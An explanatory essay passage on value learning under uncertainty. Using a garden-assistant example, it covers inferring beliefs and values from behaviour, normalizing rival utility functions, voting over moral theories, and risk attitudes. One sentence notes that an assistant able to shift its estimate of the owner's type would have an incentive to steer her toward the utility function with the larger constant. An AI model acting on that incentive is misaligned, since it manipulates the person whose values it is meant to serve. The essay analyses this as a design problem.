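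β also can't be separated from the units of utility. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities as they were, an ambiguity that *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes for travel.

Persistent mistakes are a more serious problem, because both error rules treat each choice as an independent draw. Suppose the owner loves frogs but has sprayed for three years running because she never realised that the spray drifts. An assistant that assumes she knew of the 20% risk will divide the odds that she loves frogs by nine each year, and after the third year it will put the probability at about 1 in 1,700. The computer scientist Rohin Shah made this point in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast. A softmax model can explain a habitual error only as a random one that happened to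 recur every time. The hypothesis that she wanted the result fits her choices far better, so more data makes the assistant more confident in the wrong answer.

### Inferring beliefs and values together

The assistant went wrong by taking the owner's beliefs for granted. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives an example of this difficulty, which is familiar to philosophers. Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. An observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies can conclude that he probably made a mistake.

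The garden assistant can do the same by assigning probabilities to the owner's possible beliefs. Suppose it thinks she was equally likely to have known of the 20% risk and to have thought there was none. An owner who cares a lot would then have sprayed with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, and the probability that she cares a lot falls to 0.19, between the 0.045 and the 0.30 from the two earlier cases. Unlike in those cases, the assistant also learns about her beliefs. If she does care a lot, there is now a 90% chance that she didn't know about the drift.

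This works because the assistant began with sensible probabilities for both unknowns. Behaviour alone isn't enough to determine them. In a problem with four states and three actions, a complete record of how often someone takes each action in each state gives eight independent numbers. Rawat and Rust count 57 unknown numbers in the person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor. Researchers usually get around this by assuming either the beliefs or the rewards. Economists often assume "rational expectations", which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and then solve for rewards. That assumption is wrong for the owner who never noticed the drift.

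Other studies treat the rewards as known and infer people's beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game and worked out what they believed about where to aim. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), a paper on human and machine judgement, does the same for people who choose between two answers for a known reward. It also finds that people's errors help to identify their beliefs. The choices of someone who never errs show only which answer they think is more likely, and a range of beliefs would produce the same choices. If a person errs more often when the case is close, the frequency of errors shows how strong the belief is, as long as the experiment includes cases that start out nearly certain.

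Even when a person's beliefs are known, some ambiguity about their rewards remains. Adding a bonus for entering a state and subtracting it on leaving doesn't change the person's best course of action. The reward functions with and without the bonus therefore fit the same behaviour perfectly, but they can lead to different choices once the environment changes, as it does when a machine takes over the gardening. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof that watching people in two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. Rough knowledge of the true reward helps less than one might hope. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that most of its negative results would hold even with assumptions about what that reward is like.

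Several methods now infer both unknowns at once. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) had 102 people steer a character across a grid, past a virtual robot that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed spot or chased the character. They told each participant beforehand how the robot would behave, so they knew what the participant believed. Their program multiplied the formula above over every step of the path to give a probability to each pair of a goal and a belief about the robot. People's moves revealed some information about their beliefs, though the inferences were noisy. Brooks and Szafir assume that beliefs stay fixed during the encounter. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) allows them to change, and computes a joint posterior over the person's goal and the whole sequence of beliefs they held along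 the way.

In a more recent test, *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) simulated pedestrians walking to 24 places, such as classrooms and food outlets. Each pedestrian had lasting preferences, and some wrongly believed that a few places were closed. A neural network was given a pedestrian's past trips and the start of the current one, and had to infer what the pedestrian wanted, what they believed and where they were going. The main clue to a false belief was a change of habit, since someone who used to visit a café often and has lately stopped may think it has shut.

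Halfway along the route, the network predicted the right destination 36% of the time, compared with 12% for a guess based on how often the pedestrian had visited each place. It was much weaker on beliefs, scoring 33% at finding the places that a pedestrian wrongly thought were closed, on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100%. A version of the network with no belief component predicted destinations about as well. Doering and colleagues also trained the network on the pedestrians' true beliefs and desires, which no record of real people contains, and they don't claim that these could have been inferred from behaviour alone. Their experiment therefore shows that a network can learn to infer beliefs and desires from behaviour once someone has labelled them, which is an easier problem than the garden assistant's.

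*MA-UITD* (2026) infers the rewards of several interacting agents by first estimating their beliefs and then taking those estimates as given. It leaves estimating beliefs and rewards together to future work. It also warns that behaviour is poor evidence about situations that nobody in the data has faced.

De Font-Reaulx suggests filling that gap by inferring some values from others. People value many things as a means to something else, so an observer who knows a person's end and their beliefs about the means can predict how much they value the means. If the owner guards her lettuces from slugs and believes that frogs eat slugs, she probably has a use for the frogs even if she has never thought about them. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome to a person is its value in itself plus the difference they believe it makes to everything else they value. So the assistant's estimate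 of how much she values frogs should depend on its estimate of what she knows about them.

### Values and planning errors

In all these calculations the assistant knew what form the owner's mistakes took. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when it doesn't. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which takes a reward function and returns a policy, meaning what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and ignorance. They assume the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. It only has to find a pair of *p* and *R* for which *p*(*R*) equals that policy.

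Any reward function can fit the observed behaviour, because for each one there is some planner that turns it into that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the observer does next, there is some reward function under which its regret (how far it falls short of the best it could have done) is at least half of the largest regret possible.

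Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and then build three pairs directly from the policy:

1. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the policy whatever the reward. The owner wants nothing and acts from habit.
2. The reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The owner wants to do exactly what she does, and never errs.
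3. The reward is the negative of the second one, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The owner always does the thing she least wants.

Each of these three absurd pairs needs only a few lines of code on top of the policy. No pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy, because running its planner on its reward function produces the policy. The three pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations available.

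A fourth construction takes the correct pair, reverses the sign of the reward function, and has the planner reverse it back before planning. The behaviour is the same and the program is almost the same length, but the values are the opposite. Suppose an owner loves frogs, so she weeds by hand whenever the spray would drift towards the pond. The reversed pair describes someone who values a clean bed with dead frogs at +30 and weeds by hand because she is very bad at getting what she wants. An assistant that believed this and tried to help her would wait for the wind to blow towards the pond and then spray.

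The spraying observation is ambiguous in the same way. Given that she knew of the 20% risk, her choice lowered the probability that she cares a lot from 0.30 to 0.045 because the assistant assumed that people take their best option 90% of the time. If it had assumed 10%, the same choice would have raised the probability to 0.79.

The proof depends on the choice of programming language, because anyone can invent a language in which the correct pair has a one-symbol name and every other pair has an enormously long one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages in which operations like reversing a sign or finding a maximum are short. They also need the sensible pair to be more complex than the absurd ones, which they can argue for but not prove. A sensible account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. People's judgements of what is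 rational vary between cultures, and even in one person from day to day. Nobody has found a simple recipe for reading values off behaviour, though philosophers and economists have long looked for one.

Those arguments are weaker than the constructions. They show that the sensible pair is complicated, but it should be compared with the shortest description of human behaviour, which is complicated too. If people act by running something like values through something like a flawed planner, describing those two parts may be the shortest way to describe what they do. The first three pairs, which have to include a description of the behaviour, would then be slightly longer than the true pair. The argument may also prove too much, since similar reasoning would lead physicists who prefer simple laws to explain the history of the universe by an empty starting point and a law that lists everything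 that happens, and they don't seem to end up there.

A fair answer to the comparison with physics is that brains may contain no clean division between planner and reward for a simplicity rule to find. The objection also fails to rule out the reversed pair. Suppose each of the two reversals adds one bit to a hypothesis, and each extra bit halves its prior probability. The reversed pair then has a quarter of the prior probability of the correct one, and watching the owner will not change that ratio. An assistant choosing between the two would continue to assign a 20% probability to her wanting the opposite of what she seems to want.

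So the observer does need an assumption that it can't get from behaviour, but possibly a small one. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and think that people must already share some, since they so often agree about what others want and where others go wrong. Shah and three colleagues tested two of them in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), the subject of the interview with Filan. Using simulated people with known biases, they trained a neural network as the planner and learned the rewards alongside it. With no extra assumption, the planner and rewards together reproduced the behaviour, but acting on the learned rewards earned about zero on average, the same as acting on random ones. One remedy was to start with an optimal planner and let it change only as far as the behaviour required. This amounts to assuming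 that people are roughly competent, which rules out the reversed pair. That assumption is hard to object to for weeding, but less so for decisions that people are known to make badly. The other remedy was to give the program the true rewards for half of the tasks, so that it could learn the biases there and apply them to the rest. Shah calls this one unrealistic in practice.

### Weighing whole packages of hypotheses

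The assistant can also treat the form of human error as unknown. Each of its hypotheses then covers how the world works, what people value, how they make mistakes, and what their instruction asks for. These four parts jointly predict the evidence, so the assistant updates the probability of the whole combination.

The part about error determines how much the probabilities of the other parts change. Suppose the owner says that she doesn't mind about the frogs. The assistant considers two theories equally likely: that people describe their own feelings correctly 90% of the time, and that such remarks are no better than a coin toss. On the first theory, the probability that she cares a lot falls from 0.30 to 0.045. On the second, it stays at 0.30. Combining the two theories, it falls to 0.155. The remark also raises the probability of the first theory from 0.50 to 0.57, but if she does care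 a lot, there is now an 83% chance that the second theory is right. An assistant that had settled on one theory of error beforehand would miss that connection and misread her next remark.

The fourth part is needed because people often can't say precisely what they are asking for. De Font-Reaulx gives the case of someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is harmless. An assistant told to help this person could serve the wish they have, or the one they would have if they knew the facts. The assistant faces the same choice with the frog-loving owner who never noticed the drift. "Get rid of the weeds" could mean the clean bed she expects or the result she would endorse after seeing the pond. She acts the same way on either reading, so her behaviour can't show which she meant. She could tell the assistant, which would weigh her answer by its theories of error, as it would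 any other remark.

Some packages make the same predictions about every possible observation but differ on what is good, as the correct and reversed pairs do. The designers have to choose between these on other grounds. They could favour the simpler package or the one that gives people more room to correct the assistant. Either rule is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

This requires a lot of computation. Ten hypotheses for each part make 10,000 packages, and the shortcut of averaging each part separately fails once a remark or action has made beliefs about the parts depend on each other.

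## Putting rival utility functions on one scale

In the garden example, we assumed that the two utility columns share a scale, but neither owner's preferences can establish this. If we multiply all of one owner's utilities by the same positive number, or add the same constant to all of them, she still ranks every outcome and every gamble as she did before, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather.

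The constant rarely matters. If the probability that the owner cares a lot is 0.3, adding 100 to every utility in that case raises the average value of each action by 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the actions keep their order. The constant would matter only if the assistant could change that probability, for instance by persuading her to care a lot. The assistant would then have an incentive to steer her toward the utility function with the larger constant.

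Multiplication matters a great deal. For an owner who cares little, spraying beats weeding by 9.6 − 6 = 3.6 points. For one who cares a lot, it loses by 4. If we multiply the second owner's utilities by *k*, the average advantage of spraying is

0.7 × 3.6 − 0.3 × 4*k* = 2.52 − 1.2*k*.

At *k* = 1 this is 1.32, the gap between 7.32 and 6. It falls to zero at *k* = 2.1, and above that the assistant should weed. Listing the frog-loving owner's utilities as 30, −90, 18 and 0 would represent the same preferences as before, yet the assistant would weed instead of spraying.

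Measuring regret instead of utility doesn't avoid the problem. Hines (2011) proves in *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* that the action with the lowest expected regret always has the highest average utility, so the choice changes at the same *k*.

### Probability times scale

In the sum, the scale *k* only multiplies a probability. With probability 0.30 and *k* = 2.1, the frog-loving owner has a weight of 0.63, and the other has 0.70. A probability of about 0.47 with *k* = 1 gives the same ratio, so the assistant makes the same choices. Someone watching it could not tell whether it thinks frog-lovers are common or thinks their feelings count for more.

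The 0.7 and 0.3 can also represent how much weight each value gets, rather than probabilities. Suppose the assistant knows that its owner cares about both tidiness and frogs, with a utility function of 0.7 times the first column plus 0.3 times the second. If the assistant will learn nothing more about values, it should choose the same actions for her as for an owner who might be either type. It should also choose those actions for two people who share the garden and have 70% and 30% of the say.

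These cases differ in whether new evidence can change the weights. A sign asking visitors not to disturb the frogs makes it more likely that an owner whose feelings are unknown cares a lot, but it changes nothing if the assistant already knows the owner has mixed feelings. Armstrong's agent had a reason to ask whether it should bake cakes or kill people because it gave each a 50% probability of being the right goal, and an answer could change those probabilities. If it were instead certain that cakes and deaths each had half the weight, three deaths would be worth 1.5 whatever the answer, so it would gain nothing by asking.

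Evidence about the owner also doesn't change *k*. The sign triples the odds that she cares a lot, whatever the scale. A badly chosen scale therefore keeps distorting decisions until the assistant is nearly sure how much she cares.

### When the axioms support the average

In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) used the axioms of decision theory to find when averaging over possible utility functions leads to sensible decisions, even though the average is sensitive to their units. Boutilier also considered what those conditions require of anyone who elicits preferences.

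The axioms support the average most clearly when all the candidate functions share a best outcome and a worst outcome, which get the utilities 1 and 0. A standard gamble between those two then sets the utility of every other outcome. If the assistant thinks an outcome's utility is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.2, it can treat that outcome as a gamble with a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst. Every action then reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, and the action with the highest chance also has the highest average utility.

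An interviewer who wants to use the average must therefore find the two fixed points before measuring anything else. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) calls them anchor outcomes and describes setting them to 1 and 0 as customary. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) follows this custom, normalizing the user's utility function before the first question. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013), which sorts utility functions into clusters, warns that two functions can be meaningfully compared only if they have the same zero point and scale, and assumes that the functions in its database already meet this condition.

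The garden doesn't meet the condition, because the owners agree on the best outcome, a clean bed with live frogs, but not on the worst, which is an overgrown bed for one and dead frogs for the other. The original table relies on a weaker version, with an overgrown bed at 0 and a clean bed with live frogs at 10 for both. This has some support, since the owners also agree that a half-clean bed is worth 6 and would accept the same gambles among those three outcomes. That makes *k* = 1 a natural choice, but the frog-lover might still feel everything about her garden, weeds included, three times as strongly as the other owner does.

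The gamble questions can also give the wrong utilities. Hines notes that people give too much weight to unlikely events and too little to almost certain ones, and shows that the standard questions can be incompatible with a psychological model of such people. The frog-loving owner accepted the gamble only below a 0.1 chance of dead frogs, which gave dead frogs a utility of −30. If a chance of 0.1 feels to her like 0.2, the correct figure is −10, because 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. Spraying at the actual 20% risk would then be worth the same to her as weeding, but the assistant would rate it 4 points lower. Changing *k* can't repair this error, because the error alters the distances between her own outcomes.

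### Why Savage's theorem does not supply the scale

The argument from gambles relied on the assumption that the best outcome is equally good whichever type the owner turns out to be. Leonard Savage made a similar assumption in 1954, when he showed how to derive a person's probabilities and utilities from their preferences among actions. In Savage's theory, a person is uncertain which state of the world is the true one, and a result is worth the same in every state.

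If we represent value uncertainty in this theory by treating the owner's type as a state, like the wind, we violate Savage's third postulate. It requires, roughly, that if one result is better than another in one state, it is better in all of them. A clean bed with dead frogs is better than a half-clean bed in one state (8 to 6) but worse in the other (−30 to 6). We could formally satisfy the postulate by including the owner in the description of each result, as in "dead frogs and a horrified owner". But each result could then occur in only one state, so the two states would have no common result with which to compare them.

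*Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* describes relaxing this postulate and the next one while keeping Savage's central principle, that the choice between two actions doesn't depend on states in which they have the same result. This yields expected utility with utilities that depend on the state. Doubling the utilities in one state and halving its probability relative to the others then leaves every choice unchanged. Chu and Halpern (2003), in *Great Expectations. Part I*, illustrate how much assumptions like Savage's matter. With sufficiently general notions of belief and utility, every agent, rational or not, counts as maximizing expected utility.

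Economists run into the same limit with people who are unsure of their own future tastes. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini study someone who likes to keep options open but may sometimes prefer to close them off. She acts as if she had beliefs about a set of possible future preferences. An observer can infer from her choices which preferences are in the set, but can't separate how likely each one is from how strongly she would hold it.

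### Five ways to set the scale

If preferences don't supply the scale, someone has to choose it. Stuart Armstrong, in work with Toby Ord, Owen Cotton-Barratt and William MacAskill, sets up the general problem in *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory*. There, each hypothesis about values is a class of utility functions that express the same preferences. Adding two classes makes no sense, so a method has to pick one function from each before averaging them.

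We can pick *k* using shared anchors, which give *k* = 1 in the garden, or using money. Suppose an owner who cares little about frogs would pay $50 for a clean bed instead of an overgrown one, which is $5 a point, and one who cares a lot would pay $20, or $2 a point. In dollars, *k* is 0.4. This assumes that a dollar matters equally to both. That is fairly safe for a single owner of unknown type, whose bank balance is the same either way, but it may be badly wrong for two different people. If the frog-lover is a pensioner to whom a dollar matters three times as much, *k* should be 1.2.

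The remaining methods use only the utility functions. The equal-range method rescales each function so that its best and worst outcomes are the same distance apart. The range is 10 for an owner who cares little and 40 for one who cares a lot, so *k* = 0.25. This in effect treats one owner's horror at dead frogs as no greater than the other's annoyance at an overgrown bed.

Equal variance uses all the outcomes, not just the two extremes. Over the four outcomes, the standard deviation is 3.74 for the first owner and 15.71 for the second, which gives *k* = 0.24.

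The last method scales the utility functions so that the gap between the best and worst available actions is the same under each. Spraying, weeding and doing nothing are worth 9.6, 6 and 0 to an owner who cares little, and 2, 6 and 0 to one who cares a lot. The ranges are 9.6 and 6, so *k* = 9.6/6 = 1.6. *Intertheoretic utility comparison: outcomes, strategies and utilities* gives a reason to compare actions. If one action leads to a single certain world and the other to a complicated gamble over many worlds, the choice depends only on the expected utility of each action, so most differences between utility functions over worlds don't affect it.

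All these methods favour spraying, by different margins. But suppose the assistant could also cover the bed with black plastic. An owner who cares little finds this ugly and gives it −6, while one who cares a lot thinks it no worse than weeds and gives it 0. Both would rather have the bed weeded by hand, so the new option should be irrelevant.

| Method | *k* | Advantage of spraying over weeding | *k* with plastic as an option | Advantage with plastic as an option |
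|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared anchors (overgrown bed 0, clean bed with live frogs 10) | 1 | 1.32 | 1 | 1.32 |
| Equal range over outcomes | 0.25 | 2.22 | 0.40 | 2.04 |
| Equal variance over outcomes | 0.24 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 2.02 |
| Equal range over available actions | 1.6 | 0.60 | 2.6 | −0.60 |

Under equal stakes among actions, adding the plastic makes the assistant switch from spraying to weeding, even though neither owner would choose the plastic. The plastic uses up part of the first owner's range, which leaves less of it for the difference between spraying and weeding. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore steer the decision. The two methods based on outcomes are less vulnerable to this, but they depend on how the outcomes are listed. Splitting "clean bed, frogs dead" into two lines, one for frogs that die at once and one for frogs that die within the week, lowers *k* from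 0.24 to 0.20 under equal variance. Splitting doesn't affect equal range, but a single far-fetched catastrophe on the list can shrink a function's differences between the other outcomes to almost nothing.

Seemingly technical choices can have the same effect. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents a person's values as a list of weights on different criteria, normalized so that either the weights or their squares add up to 1. According to the paper, the two normalizations are interchangeable for one person's preferences, but they are not interchangeable when averaging over several hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis puts all its weight on one criterion and another splits its weight equally between two. Switching from the first normalization to the second leaves the first hypothesis unchanged but multiplies the other's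 weights by 1.41.

People can also exaggerate their preferences. Suppose the 0.7 and 0.3 are the weights given to two people who share the garden, and the assistant rescales their reported utilities to run from 0 to 1. If both report honestly, spraying is ahead by 0.7 × 0.36 − 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.222. If the frog-lover claims that a half-clean bed is perfect and a sprayed one is worthless even if the frogs survive, the sum becomes 0.7 × 0.36 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.048, and the assistant weeds. The other person can exaggerate too, and if both do so fully, the one with the larger weight always wins. Measuring preferences in money has the same problem unless people have to pay the amounts they state.

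### Moral theories without a common unit

Moral philosophers face a version of this problem in which nobody can be asked for a scale. A person may give some credence (degree of belief) to utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total well-being they produce, and some to a deontological theory, which judges them by rules such as "do not kill". MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, discuss the proposal to maximize expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours it. The rule averages choiceworthiness over theories, weighted by credence, just as the assistant averages utility over possible owners.

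The usual objection is that the theories share no unit. Neither theory determines how many lives saved would make up for one broken promise. An improbable theory can also dominate the decision if its scale is large enough. In the garden example, a 1% chance that the owner cares a lot would rule out spraying if *k* were above 89.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on what information the theories provide. Some theories only rank options, some also measure how far apart the options are, and some measure those distances in a way that can be compared with other theories. Averaging across theories requires comparable distances. For theories without them, MacAskill and colleagues use an analogy with voting.

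The Borda rule, for example, needs only rankings, and gives an option one point for each option it beats. In the garden, spraying scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 and weeding scores 1.3, so the assistant sprays. But the rule ignores how strongly an owner prefers one option to another, and adding options can change which of the original ones scores higher. If the assistant could also weed just half or two-thirds of the bed, spraying would score 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1 and weeding the whole bed would score 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3, so the assistant would weed instead.

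### Letting the theories vote

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, implemented the analogy in working programs. Under their principle of proportional say, a theory's influence should be proportional to its credence and should not depend on the units used to express it. They first merge any theories that share a scale, then use voting for the rest.

Lehman and Ecoffet's first scheme, Nash voting, trains a separate voting agent for each theory. Every agent starts with the same budget and can vote for or against each action, with larger votes using up more of the budget. The program multiplies each vote by the theory's credence, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. In their worked example, the agent for a theory with 20% credence votes +1 for doing nothing and −2 for acting, which uses 3 of its remaining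 3.5. The agent for a theory with 80% credence votes −0.5 and +1, which uses 1.5 of its remaining 2.1. The totals are −0.2 for doing nothing and 0.4 for acting, so the program acts. The agents have 0.5 and 0.6 left for the next decision.

The second scheme, variance voting, prevents tactical voting. The program learns to estimate each action's expected future choiceworthiness under each theory, given that all the theories will continue to share control. To get a theory's vote for an action, it subtracts the theory's average over the actions from this estimate and divides by a standard deviation. Ecoffet and Lehman calculate the standard deviation from the variance averaged over all the situations the agent may meet. If they calculated it separately for each choice between two actions, every theory's vote would have the same strength, however little was at stake under that theory.

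The tests of both schemes used small grids based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit several people and the agent can divert it towards one bystander. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological one counts only harm that the agent causes. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence determined the action no matter how many people were on the track, because neither theory's voting agent had any reason to save its budget. When two such problems came in a row and the stakes of the second were unknown, the voting agents saved some of their budgets, and the number of people began to affect the decision. Variance voting took the stakes into account in both settings.

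Another grid included a compromise option, diverting the trolley towards two people, which scores −2 on the utilitarian theory and −1 on the deontological one. Pushing a large man onto the track scores −1 and −4, and doing nothing scores −*X* and 0, where *X* is the number of people on the track. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose to divert, whereas variance voting did so whenever the credences were fairly close. For a single decision with *X* = 4 and equal credences, the combined variance votes are about −0.15 for pushing, 0.33 for diverting and −0.18 for doing nothing, so diverting wins.

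Variance voting can be swayed by an action that no theory would ever choose. Ecoffet and Lehman tested this in a trolley problem with a "doomsday" action worth −300 to the utilitarian theory and −10 to the deontological one. In many cases, adding it changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. With five people on the track, one bystander and a single decision, utilitarianism needs more than 50% credence to prevail without the doomsday action and about 89% with it. The extra action did not affect Nash voting, which was often unstable in training.

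Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that some such defect is unavoidable. A deterministic voting rule can't both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless it always follows the same voter. Variance voting respects unanimity, and Ecoffet and Lehman suspect but haven't proved that Nash voting ignores irrelevant options. They deliberately don't say which method is best. Their experiments are also much simpler than a real moral decision, since the designers wrote down each theory's scores by hand and the grids had only a few possible actions.

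In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Johan Gustafsson raises a more general problem for anyone who wants to avoid comparing theories. Following the theory they find most probable can lead someone to make a series of choices that every theory they believe in ranks below the opposite series. Gustafsson argues that the Borda rule and variance normalization have the same problem.

For example, suppose the assistant considers three utility functions equally likely and faces three yes-or-no decisions. In each decision, saying yes gains 1 point on two of the functions and loses 5 on the third, and a different function loses each time. If the assistant equalizes the stakes within each decision, the loss counts only as much as each gain, so it says yes every time. After all three decisions, each function has gained 2 points and lost 5. If the assistant had used a single scale for all three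 decisions, it would have compared a loss of 5 with two gains of 1 and said no each time.

### Bargaining, and the scale it implies

When the utility functions belong to actual people, those people can negotiate the weights. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if people share the same beliefs, an agent that never passes up a chance to benefit one of them without making another worse off must maximize some weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. It does imply that even an assistant using a voting scheme acts as if it had chosen a *k*, unless it is willing to take an action that is worse than another on every utility function. Spraying implies a *k* of at most 2.1, and weeding implies a *k* of at least 2.1.

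Fixed weights stop working when people's beliefs differ. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Both prefer a robot that gives Alice the whole cake if it sees red and Bob the whole cake if it sees green, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from that arrangement, compared with 20 from an even split.

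Desai and colleagues prove that the robot must then update each person's weight by Bayes' rule, multiplying it by the probability that person gave to what the robot has observed. The robot behaves as if it were learning which utility function is correct, although nobody thinks that seeing red is evidence that Alice's wishes are the right ones. The person who predicts better gradually takes control. Both people accepted this in advance, but one may come to regret it. Alice and Bob also agree only because at least one of them is wrong about the sensors. *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* reports an alternative by Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues, who require the group to follow a unanimous preference only where its members also hold the same beliefs.

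Another approach removes *k* from the calculation. The bargaining solution that John Nash published in 1950 multiplies people's gains instead of adding them, so changing one person's scale multiplies every option's score by the same factor. If gains are measured from doing nothing, with 0.7 and 0.3 as exponents, spraying scores 9.6<sup>0.7</sup> × 2<sup>0.3</sup> = 5.997 and weeding scores 6. The assistant should therefore weed, though only narrowly, as if *k* were just above 2.1. But the answer depends on the starting point. If the black plastic went down when people failed to agree, spraying would score 8.4 and weeding 9.7. A person who gains from a particular fallback therefore has a reason to insist on it.

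Ecoffet and Lehman mention the more direct possibility of asking people what an agent should do when it is unsure and inferring a scale from their answers. The assistant could describe both types of owner and ask how likely the frog-loving one would have to be before the assistant should leave the sprayer alone. If the answer is one in three, then 2/3 × 3.6 = 1/3 × 4*k*, so *k* = 1.8, and at the assistant's own probability of 0.3 spraying is still ahead by 0.36. If the answer is one in five, then *k* = 3.6, and the assistant should weed.

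## Choosing by the average or by the spread

Suppose the scale is right, with *k* = 1, and the assistant's probabilities are right. Spraying has a higher mean than weeding, 7.32 against 6, but it has a 6% chance of a result worth −30. An assistant that considers the spread of possible values as well as the mean might decide that a cleaner bed isn't worth the risk.

### The argument for the mean

The argument begins by treating the owner's utility function as one more unknown fact, like the wind. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend this step for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, provided that the theories share a scale. A person can assign probabilities to moral theories even if each theory is necessarily true or necessarily false. The thousandth digit of π is also fixed, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to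 $1 for a bet that returns $10 if the digit is a 7.

MacAskill and Ord also describe Sophie, who is sure that she shouldn't eat any animal that counts as a person, but unsure whether chickens do. Her doubt may be about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person, and she can't tell which. If the two doubts called for different decision rules, she might have to work hard to find out which one she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken. MacAskill and Ord think this would be bizarre. Using one rule for both kinds of doubt is even easier to justify for the garden assistant, because how much an owner cares about frogs is an ordinary fact about the owner.

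The second premise is that the assistant's own choices satisfy the usual axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists von Neumann and Morgenstern's four:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
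- Independence: mixing the same third option into two gambles, with the same probability, doesn't change which of them is better.

An agent that satisfies these axioms maximizes the average of some utility function, but that function needn't be its owner's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* makes the same point about utilitarians. Someone who thinks only total welfare matters could obey the axioms while maximizing the average of any increasing function of total welfare, including one that makes them very cautious. The assistant could likewise obey the axioms while giving losses more weight than its owner does.

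The third premise rules this out. The owner's utilities come from the gambles she would accept, so they already include her dislike of risk. If the chance of drift were 0.09 instead of 0.2, spraying would be worth 9.82 to an owner who cares little about frogs and 6.4 to one who cares a lot. Both possible owners would choose it over weeding, but an assistant that gave the −30 extra weight might weed anyway.

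If the assistant satisfies the axioms and follows its possible owners whenever they all agree, Harsanyi's theorem applies to those possible owners as it does to a group of actual people, so the assistant must maximize a weighted sum of their expected utilities. If the utilities share a scale and each owner's weight is that owner's probability, the sum is the mean.

The argument allows caution in the weights. Someone who thinks the calculation gives too little weight to a frog-lover's horror can raise *k*, and above 2.1 the assistant will weed. But raising *k* makes a claim about how much the frog-lover has at stake, and that claim needs the same kind of support as any other choice of scale.

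### Reasons for more caution

Many people's choices violate the independence axiom. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No utility function gives the preferred option a higher average utility in both cases.

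The philosopher Lara Buchak's explanation is that people may reasonably give extra weight to what happens in the worse cases. In Buchak's formula, the value of an action starts at the utility of its worst result. Each improvement on that result is then added after multiplying it by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², spraying is worth

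−30 + 0.94² × 38 + 0.80² × 2 = 4.86,

so the assistant should weed.

If the owner makes her own decisions in this way, the third premise fails, because her utility function doesn't contain her whole attitude to risk. The assistant should then treat the risk from wind as she would. That still doesn't determine how cautious it should be about not knowing her values, because her attitude to the risk from wind doesn't establish her attitude to the risk of being misunderstood.

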